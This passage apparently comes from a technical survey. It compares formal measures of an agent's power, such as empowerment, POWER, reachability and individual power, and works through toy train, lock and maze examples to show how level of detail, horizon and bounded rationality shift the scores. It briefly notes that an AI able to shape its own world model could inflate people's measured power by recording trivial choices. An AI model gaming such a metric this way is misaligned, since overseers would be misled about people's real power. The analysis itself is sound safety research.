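In Thorstad's example, most reward functions favour Dreamland because it has so many states, but the modeller decides whether those states count as different. Any model involves the same choice. For example, a model of a traveller reaching a town can include the weather and the seat the traveller sat in, or leave them out. The world is the same either way, so the traveller's power should ideally be the same too.

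A refinement splits an outcome into several versions whose probabilities under each action add up to the original outcome's probability. Coarse-graining is the reverse. The strictest requirement is that neither changes the score. A looser one lets scores change but not the ranking of situations. The loosest requires only that scores change in a predictable direction, for example that extra detail never lowers the score.

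Whether the score should change when states are described in more detail depends on who controls the added detail. If it is sunny on half of all arrivals, whichever train the traveller takes, recording the weather adds nothing to what the traveller can bring about, so the score should not change. If the traveller can choose a window or an aisle seat, recording the seat adds something they can decide. A higher score is then defensible, although few people would say that choosing a seat doubles the traveller's power.

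### Splitting two outcomes into four

The example starts with two trains, each certain to reach a different town, and splits each town into two versions. In the second row of the table, the two versions of a town are equally likely. In the third, the traveller chooses between them. Each version has an independent uniform reward and counts as a separate goal. Individual power leaves out the starting state and discounting.

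| Description | Empowerment | POWER | Reachability score | Reachability, averaged over outcomes | Individual power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two towns | 1 bit | 0.667 | 2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Chance picks the version | 1 bit | 0.617 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Traveller picks the version | 2 bits | 0.800 | 4 | 1 | 2 bits |

When chance picks the version, only empowerment and the reachability score stay the same. POWER falls because each train now leads to the average of two rewards. The average reachability halves because the same total is spread over twice as many outcomes. The side-effect penalties described earlier use an average over states, so a designer who records an extra coin toss in every state halves the penalty for losing access to a town unless they also double the penalty's weight.

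In the model, the second row is the same menu as the choice between two coin tosses that Heitzig and Potham use to motivate reliability preference, so it has the same scores. But any certain outcome becomes a lottery once the modeller records something that chance decides. If each town has m equally likely versions, individual power with single-state goals is

1 + (1 − ζ) × log₂ m bits

At ζ = 2, a thousand versions lower the score to about −9 bits. If the starting state were included, the score would approach 0 instead. The score is independent of m only at ζ = 1, which reliability preference rules out.

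Describing some states in more detail than others can reverse a ranking. Suppose one station has guaranteed trains to three towns and another has guaranteed trains to two, so the first ranks higher on every measure. The modeller then records whether the weather is sunny, cloudy or wet, each with probability 1/3, but only for the first station's towns. The first station's POWER falls from 0.75 to 0.642, below the second station's 0.667, and its individual power falls from 1.585 bits to 0, below the second station's 1 bit.

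The direction of the change is also unpredictable. Suppose the weather changes every day at random, and the traveller stays in the town after arriving. Someone who wants to be in town A on a sunny day only has to wait. The reachability score without discounting doubles from 2 to 4, and individual power at γ = 0.9 rises from 0.70 to 1.42 bits. The traveller still has no influence on the weather, but both measures include each kind of weather among the outcomes the traveller can reach.

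Comparisons across most goals also depend on how the states are described. Turner and colleagues' method ranked the station with trains to towns A and B above the one with a single train to town C. If the modeller splits town C into three versions, one for each seat the traveller can choose, the second station has three sure options and the ranking reverses.

### Why merging outcomes can only lower empowerment

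Empowerment does satisfy the loosest requirement, because merging outcomes never raises it and splitting them never lowers it. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory which holds that processing a received signal cannot add information about the signal that was sent.

Suppose one observer sees the town and the seat, and another sees only the town. Both try to work out which action the traveller took. Because the town is part of what the first observer sees, the information splits exactly into two parts:

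information from town and seat = information from town + extra information from seat once the town is known

The extra information can't be negative, so the fine description gives at least as much information as the coarse one for every probability distribution over the traveller's actions. Empowerment is the maximum of this information over those distributions, so it is also at least as high under the fine description.

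The equation also explains the table. If the version is random, with the same probabilities under every action, it holds no extra information about the action, so empowerment stays at 1 bit. If the traveller picks the version, it can hold 1 extra bit. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) extends the inequality to a more general measure of influence, which covers agents that react to what they observe along the way.

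But the inequality doesn't guarantee that rankings stay the same when the description changes. Suppose one station has trains to two towns, each with 10 seats, and another has a train to one town with 100 seats. If the modeller records only towns, the first station gives 1 bit of empowerment and the second gives 0. If the modeller also records seats at both stations, the first gives 4.32 bits and the second gives 6.64.

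Controllable detail can also raise the score without limit. A traveller who can stand anywhere along one metre of platform has 6.64 bits of empowerment if the model records position to the centimetre, and 9.97 if it records position to the millimetre. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that in continuous models an agent can have unlimited empowerment even when all the futures it can choose between are arbitrarily close together. If a reward changes only gradually with position, those futures are all worth nearly the same. Noise in the agent's movements would cap the score, because the outcomes of aiming for nearby positions would then overlap.

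The inclusion ordering is safer because merging outcomes can't reverse a strict ranking, though it can turn one into a tie. If every lottery over towns and seats available at one station is also available at another, the same must be true of lotteries over towns alone. Oberman uses an equivalent condition, that one station does at least as well as the other for every utility function, and this includes utility functions that ignore seats. Splitting outcomes can leave a pair unranked, and with enough detail few pairs remain ranked. For example, a station with trains to A and B ranks above a station with only a train to A, but the two become unranked if the modeller records that only the second station's train has a dining car.

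### Rewards that survive a split

Splitting a state changes the population of goals over which POWER is averaged, as well as the description, because the modeller draws new rewards for the versions. POWER therefore has no equivalent of the data-processing inequality to keep it from changing. If the two versions of a town always had the same reward, POWER would stay at 0.667 in both rows of the table.

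The score would also stay the same after the chance split if the modeller set each town's reward to the average reward of its versions. But the average of two independent uniform rewards is not uniform, since middling values are more likely than extreme ones. The rule "give every state an independent uniform reward" therefore produces a different distribution of goals depending on how finely the states are described.

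Ji and colleagues repair this with normally distributed rewards, which stay normal when averaged. Each state s gets an independent reward with mean 0 and variance 1/b(s), where b is a reference distribution that gives each state a share of the total. With two towns, each share is 1/2 and each variance is 2. If each town is split evenly into two states, each state has a share of 1/4 and a variance of 4, and the average of a town's two rewards again has variance 2. The expected reward of the better town is therefore 0.80 before and after the split. If every state had variance 1 instead, the split would lower that expected reward from 0.56 to 0.40.

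The repair works only if the modeller chooses b well. Suppose they split town A but not town B and then give all three states equal weight. The variance of the expected reward is now 1.5 for A and 3 for B, although neither town has changed. To avoid this, the modeller has to divide A's original half of the weight between its two versions in proportion to their probabilities. If A is sunny three days in four but sun and rain get equal weight, the variance of A's expected reward rises by a quarter. So b has to include a judgement about how much each part of the world counts, made before anyone refines the model.

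This repair also increases the effect of controllable detail on the score. If the traveller picks the version, they get the best of four rewards with variance 4, which averages 2.06, about 2.6 times the original 0.80. With uniform rewards, the average rises only from 0.667 to 0.8.

Ji and colleagues use these rewards to connect empowerment with usefulness. They prove that in finite models, an agent's average best reward is at least about 0.34 for each bit of empowerment. With two towns, the guaranteed minimum is 0.34 and the actual value is 0.80. The guarantee fails when rewards vary much more across some states than others. An agent can then have arbitrarily high empowerment and gain almost nothing from it, because the differences it controls don't affect the reward. The train with 100 seats is an example if travellers care only about towns.

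Another repair is to attach rewards to features of a state, such as the town, instead of to the state itself. POWER is then 0.667 however many seats and kinds of weather the model records. The modeller has to decide which features matter, but can weight them instead of simply including or excluding each one. If nine-tenths of the reward comes from the town and one-tenth from the version, with each part independent and uniform, POWER is 0.65 when chance picks the version and 0.67 when the traveller does. The corresponding values are 0.617 and 0.8 when each version has its own separate reward. A wrong guess about a minor feature therefore has little effect on POWER if the modeller gives that feature a small weight.

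### Goals as sets of states

Individual power already includes a similar repair, because its goals can be sets of states. The goal "Be in town A" contains every version of town A, so the traveller's capability for it stays at 1 after any split. With one such goal for each town, individual power is 1 bit in all three rows of the table.

In a footnote to *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham reject single final states as goals because such goals are too specific for complex environments and "would not behave well under world model refinements". The canonical goal family they later propose has the same problem because it makes every state a goal.

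Defining goals as sets of states keeps the score the same only if the list of goals doesn't change when the model gets finer. If the modeller keeps the two town goals but adds a goal for each of the four versions, individual power becomes 1.585 bits when chance picks the version and 2.585 bits when the traveller does.

Including every non-empty set of states to avoid the choice also fails. With two towns there are three such sets, and the traveller can attain each for certain, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. After the chance split there are 15. Seven of them contain both versions of at least one town, so the traveller can attain them for certain. The other eight each have a capability of 1/2. The squared capabilities sum to 7 + 8 × 1/4 = 9, which gives 3.17 bits. Adding detail that the traveller doesn't control therefore doubles their score, whereas with single-state goals it reduced the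 score to zero.

The earlier version of individual power requires that a person cannot move between states in the same goal, so that the goal's value is the probability of reaching it. If the weather in town A changes from day to day, the goal "be in A" breaks this rule, because a person who stays there moves between sunny and rainy states. The modeller then has to choose a date and use a goal like "be in A on day 10" instead. The later version avoids this by counting a goal as attained once the person reaches any state in it.

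When Heitzig and Potham derived their formula for capability, they considered adding axioms about refinement but decided against it because these would need complicated extra notation. They chose the simplest formula that satisfied their other axioms. They also warn that the level of detail in an AI system's world model could introduce errors, leading to convenient but inaccurate models and "wishful thinking". A system that can influence its own model could raise people's measured power by recording more of their trivial decisions.

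### Merging states that behave alike

One could also set the level of detail with a rule that merges states if and only if they behave identically. Under bisimulation, the standard version of this rule in reinforcement learning, two states go in the same group if each action gives the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability.

Without the condition on rewards, the rule would depend only on where actions lead. The modeller could put every state into one group, since every action from that group leads back into it. Even towns A and B would merge, because the traveller stays put in both. Both trains would then lead to the same group, and the traveller would have 0 bits of empowerment.

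*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses a distance that adds the same two parts, the difference in immediate reward and the discounted difference in where the actions lead. When the distance is zero, merging loses nothing. This distance suits an agent with a known task. If only the town affects the reward, windows and aisles merge, while A and B stay separate.

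A measure of power has to cover many goals, but which states can be merged depends on the reward function. If only town A has value, for example, town B can be grouped with every other failure. The modeller could merge only states that are equivalent under every reward function, but no states qualify if each has an independent reward. To use bisimulation, the modeller therefore has to decide which differences could matter to anyone, which amounts to choosing features again.

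Rosas also allows approximate mergers. Once the agent has solved the simplified problem, its estimate of the best attainable value is off by at most the abstraction error divided by 1 − γ. The abstraction error is a worst-case bound on how much the mergers distort rewards and transitions. At γ = 0.9, an abstraction error of 0.01 can put attainable utility off by up to 0.1. The method starts with a coarse model and refines it once a finer model would bring more improvement than further learning within the current one. This gives a sensible stopping point for someone learning a task, but a measure of power has no single task that could determine when to stop.

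Merging the states an agent acts from causes a different problem from merging the outcomes it can reach. Suppose train 1 goes to town A and train 2 to town B on odd days, and the reverse on even days. A traveller who knows the date has 1 bit of empowerment. If the modeller merges odd and even days, each train appears to go to either town with equal probability, so empowerment falls to 0 and POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.5.

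Whether this is a mistake depends on what the traveller knows. The merged model is right for a traveller who can't tell the days apart. If the traveller can, the modeller should also relabel the actions, so that "take the train to A" means train 1 on odd days and train 2 on even days. Rosas's method merges actions along with states for this reason. Its example is walking, where moving the free leg forward takes a command to the right or left leg, depending on which is on the ground.

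Klyubin and colleagues address the same problem with contexts, which are groups of states that an agent can tell apart. Coarser contexts never raise the agent's average empowerment, so they look for the simplest set of contexts that does not lower it. In the railway example, that set distinguishes only odd days from even days. This is the only fix here that determines part of the description without relying on anyone's preferences, but it applies only to the states from which the agent acts, so the modeller still has to choose how to describe the results.

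### Choosing what the agent can sense

The original form of empowerment addresses this by counting only the results that the agent perceives. A sensor coarse-grains states by merging all those that produce the same reading. If it registers only the town, the traveller has 1 bit of empowerment however many seats there are.

Klyubin and colleagues' first example was a maze in which the agent's sensor gave its location. On the open grid described earlier, such an agent has 3.70 bits of empowerment over two steps, because it can reach 13 cells. If the sensor also recorded the last move, all 25 sequences of two moves would give different readings, and empowerment would be 4.64 bits, even though the agent could still reach only the same 13 cells.

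Abel and colleagues make this dependence explicit by defining empowerment relative to an interface, a fixed set of actions that the agent can take and observations that it can receive. If a robot gets a sharper camera, for example, its empowerment can rise even though it can do nothing new, because it can now distinguish results that used to look alike.

A measure based on perception can also leave out too much. Someone who sends money abroad and never hears what became of it has no empowerment over the result, although the money may have changed other people's lives. The same is true of a factory owner who pollutes a river and never learns of the damage downstream. Measuring empowerment over the state of the world would include both effects, but it would also include seats unless the modeller left them out.

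## How the time horizon changes the ranking

After choosing how to describe the states, a modeller must decide how far ahead to look. This means setting a number of steps, n, for empowerment, and a discount factor, γ, for POWER, the reachability score and individual power. Ideally, changing n or γ would not reverse the ranking of two situations, but it can for all of these measures.

### Two outcomes now or eight later

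At station A, a traveller can board either of two trains, each certain to reach a different town one step later. Station B has a single train, which runs to a junction. The traveller can't stay at the junction and must take one of eight trains, each certain to reach a different town. A traveller who reaches any of the ten towns stays there permanently.

Over one step, empowerment is 1 bit at A and 0 at B, because the traveller at B can only end up at the junction. Over two steps, it is still 1 bit at A but log₂ 8 = 3 bits at B.

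*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) replaces the number of steps with a discount factor, γ. The agent commits to a policy, and an observer sees the state at a random later time, with each step γ times as likely as the one before. The score is the most bits this state can give about the policy. At A the observer always learns 1 bit. At B the observer finds the traveller at the junction with probability 1 − γ and learns nothing. Otherwise the observer learns 3 bits, so the score is 3γ.

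For POWER, each state has an independent uniform reward, as before. The traveller at B gets the junction's reward for one step and the best of eight rewards from then on. In the table, each state is a goal for individual power, and both individual power and the reachability score exclude the starting station.

| Measure | Station A | Station B | B ranks higher if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over n steps | 1 bit | 0 bits for n = 1, then 3 bits | n ≥ 2 |
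| Empowerment at a random later time | 1 bit | 3γ bits | γ > 1/3 |
| POWER | 2/3 | 0.5(1 − γ) + (8/9)γ | γ > 3/7 |
| Reachability score | 2γ | γ + 8γ² | γ > 1/8 |
| Individual power (ζ = 2) | log₂(2γ²) | log₂(γ² + 8γ⁴) | γ > 0.354 |

When γ is between 1/8 and 3/7, the reachability score ranks B higher and POWER ranks A higher. At γ = 0.3, for example, the reachability scores are 0.6 for A and 1.02 for B, while POWER is 0.667 for A and 0.617 for B. Two people who agree on the model and the discount factor can therefore still disagree about which station gives the traveller more power. The rankings differ because the reachability score counts all eight towns separately, whereas POWER depends on the best available reward, and the best of eight uniform rewards is on average only a third higher than the best of two.

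POWER's threshold depends partly on the junction's reward. If that reward were always 0, B would need a γ above 3/4. The traveller can't control the junction's reward, so this part of the score reflects luck.

For individual power, B ranks higher when γ^ζ is above 1/8. If the world is deterministic and the person plans perfectly, γ and ζ affect the score only through γ^ζ. A modeller who raises ζ to reward reliability therefore also discounts the future more heavily. At ζ = 2, a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as 0.81 at ζ = 1.

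The highest-ranked places also shift in larger models. Ji and colleagues map empowerment in a space divided by a wall with a door. At γ = 0.5, the regions of high empowerment include the door and the middle of each side. At γ = 0.95, they lie around the door.

### Where the discount factor comes from

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and ignores the agent's own discount factor, which POWER uses. This is a good reason to prefer POWER for measuring how useful a position is to a particular agent. But an agent's patience is one of its preferences, so POWER can differ between agents with the same options. At station B, a traveller with γ = 0.9 has a POWER of 0.85 and one with γ = 0.2 has 0.58, although they can board the same trains. Someone asking what an AI system could bring about within a year would not want the answer to be lower because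 the system is impatient.

Heitzig and Potham discount for a different reason: goals can become irrelevant before a person attains them. Their axioms require the capability for any goal not yet attained to be below 1, but don't require exponential discounting. Heitzig and Potham call the exponential form a "pragmatic choice" of the simplest formula.

The effect of a discount factor γ also depends on the length of a step. At 0.9 per day, a goal one day away keeps 90 percent of its value, but at 0.9 per hour it keeps only 8 percent. If the modeller divides each step into shorter ones, the scores change unless γ is adjusted too.

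### Very short and very long horizons

As γ approaches 0, POWER approaches the average of the best expected reward at the next step. This average is 2/3 at A and 1/2 at B. It is also 1/2 at any station with a single exit, whether the exit leads to eight towns or to a prison.

As γ approaches 0, the reachability score approaches 0 everywhere, but the ranking still has a limit. In a world without chance, the score with the starting state left out equals what network researchers call decay centrality. *On Decay Centrality* (Tsakas, 2016) covers this measure in connected networks with two-way links. For small enough γ, decay centrality ranks places by their number of immediate neighbours, then breaks ties by the number of places two steps away, and so on.

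*Centrality Measures in Networks* (2016) notes that as γ approaches 1, a place's decay centrality approaches the size of the part of the network it belongs to. In a connected network, this size is the same for every place. But small differences remain when γ is just below 1, and Tsakas proves that the places with the shortest total distance to all others then rank highest.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so it also has a limit at γ = 1, where only long-run behaviour counts. They describe each policy by the share of time the agent spends in each state over an infinite future. In a world without chance, the agent eventually repeats a cycle, which may be a single state. POWER at γ = 1 is the average, over reward functions, of the best long-run average reward. If the long-run cycles available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from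 another, the first state has at least as much POWER at γ = 1 for most distributions. A offers two such cycles and B offers eight, so B ranks higher.

This limit ignores everything temporary, including how long the agent has to wait. If station B's train passes through k junctions in a row before the choice of eight towns, its POWER is

0.5(1 − γᵏ) + (8/9)γᵏ

B then ranks higher only if γᵏ is above 3/7, which requires γ to be above 0.919 for 10 junctions and above 0.992 for 100. At γ = 1, B ranks higher for any number of junctions. By continuity, B also ranks higher when γ is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on the length of the journey.

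Human life is a more serious case because everyone eventually dies. If a model includes death as a permanent state with its own uniformly distributed reward, every policy ends in the same long-run cycle, so everyone has a POWER of 1/2 at γ = 1, whether they are free or in prison.

Even when γ is below 1, a high value can make POWER nearly equal across states. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

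Empowerment has a similar problem. In Klyubin and colleagues' maze of 100 cells, one-step empowerment depends only on the walls right next to the agent. Over five steps, the scores range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. With enough steps, the agent can reach every cell from any starting cell, so each cell scores log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. Empowerment researchers call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another.

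Empowerment may also have no limit as the number of steps n grows. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the score depends on whether n is odd or even. The same happens to a ferry passenger who must repeatedly sail from a harbour to one of two islands and straight back. Starting from the harbour, the passenger's empowerment is 1 bit for odd n, because they can end on either island, and 0 for even n, because they always end in the harbour. POWER for the same passenger converges to 7/12.

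A longer horizon can also lower POWER. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but must then return at once. Its POWER falls from 2/3 near γ = 0 to 7/12 near γ = 1, because it can be in the neighbouring state only every other step. The two trains that each went to the wrong town one time in ten give a POWER of 0.633 at every γ, so they rank below this agent's position when γ is under 1/4 and above it when γ is larger.

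### Delay invariance

Heitzig and Potham's axiom of delay invariance requires that if a person has less power in one situation than in another, they still have less after every capability in both situations is multiplied by the same factor between 0 and 1. This is weaker than requiring that the ranking never depend on the horizon. Heitzig and Potham also use the axiom in their proof that the axioms determine the form of individual power.

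In the paper's example, one state leads with certainty to the next. If the person attains no goals while waiting, one step of delay multiplies every capability by γ. The sum inside the logarithm is then multiplied by γ^ζ, so individual power changes by ζ × log₂ γ. At γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, each step of waiting lowers power by 0.304 bits, whatever the goals are. If the trains at stations A and B both leave one step late, both scores fall by this amount and the gap between them stays the same.

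But under their rules a person always attains at least one goal, even while waiting. Suppose each state is a goal, including the one the person starts in. At γ = 0.9, an extra step of waiting raises A's score from 1.39 to 1.64 bits and lowers B's from 2.82 to 2.75. B still scores higher than A, but waiting no longer lowers both scores by the same amount.

A shared delay doesn't change rankings by POWER or the reachability score either, because the delayed score still increases with the original one. A forced wait of one step turns a POWER of P into 0.5(1 − γ) + γP, and a reachability score of R into γ(1 + R).

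Empowerment over a fixed number of steps fails the test. Over two steps, B has 3 bits of empowerment and A has 1. If both travellers first have to wait one step, the traveller from B gets only as far as the junction, so B has 0 bits while A still has 1. The ranking reverses because the number of steps acts as a deadline, and waiting uses up one of the steps. This reversal is reasonable if there is a real deadline, such as having to reach a town by nightfall, so delay invariance is not always desirable.

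The axiom doesn't apply to unequal delays, which cause the original reversal between A and B. Lowering γ from 0.4 to 0.3 multiplies the capability for each of A's towns by 0.75 and for each of B's towns by 0.5625. At ζ = 2, this moves A from below B to above it.

Waiting also lowers the score under delay invariance. At 0.304 bits per step, ten steps reduce it by slightly more than the 3 bits that a person gains by having eight sure outcomes instead of one. Heitzig and Potham value the property because a common delay lowers the scores of all of an AI system's options by the same amount. This leaves the system's relative chances of choosing each option unchanged, which they expect to discourage it from disempowering people even in the far future.

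### A curve instead of one number

No single horizon suits every purpose, so one could report power as a curve over the horizon n. Station A's empowerment is 1 bit for every n, while station B's starts at 0 and then jumps to 3 bits. The curves show that A gives more power in the short run and B gives more in the long run, which a single number cannot show.

One situation would then rank above another only if its curve was at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere. Tsakas gives a simple test for decay centrality. Count the places that someone can reach within one step, within two steps, and so on. If one starting point has at least as many as another at every stage, and more at some stage, it has the higher score for every γ between 0 and 1. This is because the discounted score is a weighted sum of those counts, with positive weights:

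(1 − γ) × the sum over k of γᵏ × (number of places within k steps)

Station A has counts of 2 and 2, and station B has 1 and 9, so the test leaves them unranked.

A curve over γ can still fail to show a reversal in the ranking. Suppose a traveller can reach 3, 4 and 6 places from one station within one, two and three steps, and 2, 5 and 5 from another. The first station has the higher reachability score for every γ between 0 and 1, but a traveller with exactly two steps can reach more places from the second. A curve over the number of steps, n, would show this.

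Turner and colleagues describe two situations with equal empowerment for every n, although one gives the agent more control over its path. For example, a traveller chooses between two junctions. In one network, each junction leads to a different town. In the other, each junction leads to both towns. Empowerment is 1 bit over one step and 1 bit over two in both networks, but the traveller can choose the junction and the town independently only in the second. At γ = 1/2, POWER is 0.617 in the first network and 0.667 in the second.

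A few points on the curve may be enough in practice. Tsakas simulated random networks and found that in the vast majority, the place with the highest decay centrality is one with the most neighbours below a single threshold, and one with the shortest total distance to the others above it. A short-run score, a long-run score and the crossover point would summarize such a network well. In Klyubin and colleagues' maze, even a short horizon gave information about the whole maze, because cells with high empowerment also tended to have short average distances to all other cells. But a short horizon can't work when something important lies just beyond it, as the eight towns do for a traveller at station B who looks only one step ahead.

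An AI system designed to maximize power needs a single number, so its designer has to combine the points on the curve. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) does this by adding up empowerment over many values of n, with a discount factor λ that gives longer horizons less weight. The ranking then depends on λ and the longest horizon included, although the paper presents the sum as a way to avoid choosing a horizon. Station B ranks higher when λ is above 1/2 if the sum includes only one and two steps, and when λ is above 1/3 if it includes every horizon.

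A specific use for the measure can often determine the horizon. For example, someone checking whether people could shut down an AI system within an hour needs those people's score for one hour, even if they would have far more power over a year.

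## Agents that cannot find or carry out the best plan

POWER, the reachability score and empowerment each take a maximum over the agent's policies or actions, whether or not the agent could find the best one.

Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you pick a winning lottery ticket, although nobody would say that you have the power to win. In a talk posted on LessWrong, TurnTrout gave the example of a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot you. Some strange series of twitches might incapacitate everyone who sees it. If so, every optimal policy starts with those twitches, and your average attainable utility is still high.

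### A six-digit lock

Suppose a lock has a six-digit code and jams after three wrong attempts. For each possible code, one of the agent's policies is to type it, so an optimal-policy measure treats the agent as able to open the lock whatever the code is. But an agent that doesn't know the code has a three-in-a-million chance of opening it.

Schwarz discusses a similar case in *Ability and Possibility*, where Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. Intuitively, she can't open it. This is a problem for the view that "can" means only that the event is possible, because Maisy could happen to dial the right numbers.

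The modeller can fix this by including the agent's ignorance in the model. There are now a million possible starting states, one for each code, and the agent can't tell them apart. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) calls a strategy uniform if it picks the same action in any two states that look the same to the agent. If the agent can see how many tries it has used, it can type three different codes, but they have to be the same three whatever the real code is. The order of the two operations then matters:

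- Take the best policy for each code, then average over codes: the chance of success is 1.
- Average over codes for each policy, then take the best policy: the chance of success is 0.000003.

The table gives the scores if the only outcomes are "open" and "shut", the agent can always leave the lock shut, and rewards are uniform.

| Model | Empowerment | POWER | Reachability score |
|---|---|---|---|
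| Policy may depend on the code | 1 bit | 0.667 | 2 |
| Policy may not depend on the code | 0.0000016 bits | 0.5000005 | 1.000003 |

Requiring a uniform strategy is not enough without the averaging. Typing 471902 in every state is a uniform strategy, and it works if the code is 471902. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) distinguishes objective ability, which requires a strategy to succeed from the actual state, from subjective ability, which requires it to succeed from every state the agent considers possible. The agent has only the objective ability to open the lock. Objective ability still matters to someone worried that the code might leak.

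A measure of power can still satisfy weak option monotonicity when the agent is ignorant of some facts, because the agent still chooses the best of the policies it can follow. The lock example shows only that the measure should exclude policies that depend on facts the agent doesn't know.

### Calculations the agent cannot do

Adding beliefs to the model doesn't help if the agent has all the facts but can't work out what follows from them. Suppose the agent reads on a note beside the lock that the code is six particular digits from the middle of the smaller prime factor of a number several hundred digits long. Only one code fits the note, so an agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must give that code a probability of 1. In the model, the agent then opens the lock every time, but a real agent that can't factor the number is no better off than it was without the note.

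Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the same problem. In ordinary information theory, an opponent's encrypted messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Their alternative depends on V, the set of prediction rules that an observer can use:

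usable information = H_V(code) − H_V(code | note)

Here H_V is the lowest average surprise the observer can achieve with the rules in V, where an event predicted with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information, and the note provides log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits. If no rule in V lets the observer use the number to predict better, the note provides 0 bits.

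Factoring the number would raise the usable information from 0 to 19.9 bits, so computation can create usable information. Usable information therefore violates the data-processing inequality, which guarantees that merging outcomes never raises empowerment. A version of empowerment built on usable information would lose that guarantee.

Xu and colleagues also note that cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. When undiscounted reachability is used to measure side effects, the score need not fall if a program encrypts someone's files and destroys the key, because some policy would enter the right key and recover the files.

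The gap can be large in games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play by learning only from the rules of the game. The rules already determine the best policy, so an optimal-policy measure gives AlphaZero the same score before and after training. The paper also proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited compute can learn from data. Like usable information, this measure concerns learning and prediction, but a measure of power must also cover what the agent then does.

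### Scoring the policy an agent would use

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues replace the best policy with one chosen by a function called pol, which takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns, informally, the best policy the agent knows about. The suboptimal version of POWER is the normalized value the agent would get from these policies, averaged over reward functions.

In their example, an agent chooses between going left and going right, and then picks one of 10^(10^10) actions, a number with ten billion zeros. On the left, half of the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. On the right, one action leads to outcome 3, one leads to outcome 4, and all the others lead to outcome 5. With uniform rewards, an optimal agent has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that learns by trying actions will almost certainly never find the ones that lead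 to outcomes 3 and 4, so the ranking is reversed for it, with a POWER of 2/3 on the left and only 1/2 on the right.

The agent's score at the start also rises as it learns. It is 1/2 while the agent acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. By this measure, someone who learns the code to a lock gains power even though the lock hasn't changed.

It is difficult to decide what pol should be. In the talk, Turner suggested treating a person as a learning algorithm that takes a history of observations and a goal, and returns a policy. One listener objected that a trained game-playing program has no obvious place to insert a new goal. Turner agreed that this would be a problem for implementing the measure, but defended it as a conceptual tool. Another listener asked how to tell which plans a human could find. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's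 data or stopping its search after a set time, but had no "clean answers".

An agent's measured power can depend on the time limit. An agent that needs a week to factor the number on the note has almost no power over the lock if the limit is six days, but full power if it is eight. The agent can also partly control how long it needs. A rich agent could rent more computers and finish in a day. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), which builds on Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, describes agents that decide how much computation and money to spend on a decision.

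Limiting the agent's budget is easier, but it solves a different problem. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines "feasible empowerment" as channel capacity restricted to the action sequences that fit the agent's budget. Typing the right code uses no more of the budget than typing a wrong one, so if the model treats the code as fixed, an agent whose budget allows six key presses still has 1 bit of feasible empowerment.

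### When a longer menu lowers power

Heitzig and Potham sketch a behaviour model for individual power in which a person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise follows a Boltzmann policy, taking each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × value). A higher β means fewer mistakes. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) treats β as a measure of how easily an agent can process information. The agent becomes a perfect maximizer as β goes to infinity and follows its default as β goes to 0.

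Suppose a menu has k options, each certain to lead to a different outcome, and each outcome is a goal. For any one goal, the intended option has a value of 1 and the others 0, so the person picks the intended option with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Leaving out discounting and the starting state, all k goals have this capability, so

Individual power = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + k − 1)

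A longer menu increases the first term but makes mistakes more likely, which increases the amount subtracted. The two effects balance when the derivative with respect to k is zero:

1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), which gives k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the peak is at about 19 options. The table uses β = 3. Its last column shows the suboptimal version of POWER, with uniform rewards, for someone who aims for their favourite outcome with the same error rate.

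| Options | Chance of picking the intended one | Empowerment | Individual power (ζ = 1) | Individual power (ζ = 2) | Suboptimal POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| 2 | 95% | 1 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.651 |
| 7 | 77% | 2.81 | 2.43 | 2.05 | 0.774 |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 | 3.32 | 2.40 | 0.726 |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 | 4.08 | 1.51 | 0.579 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 9.97 | 4.30 | −1.36 | 0.509 |

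At ζ = 2, individual power violates weak option monotonicity for any menu of more than 19 options. With more than 364 options, the person scores lower than someone with no choice.

At ζ = 1, individual power has no peak and keeps rising towards a limit of β/ln 2, which is 4.33 bits here. The fall in this measure therefore comes from mistakes combined with extra weight on reliability. Suboptimal POWER gives reliability no extra weight but still peaks, at 7 options, because it counts how bad the wrong outcomes are.

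The table also shows that Heitzig and Potham's inequality fails for people who make mistakes. Under the inequality, individual power should be at least as large as empowerment at ζ = 1, but with two options it is already lower, at 0.93 bits compared with 1 bit. Empowerment doesn't change with β because its formula doesn't include how the person behaves.

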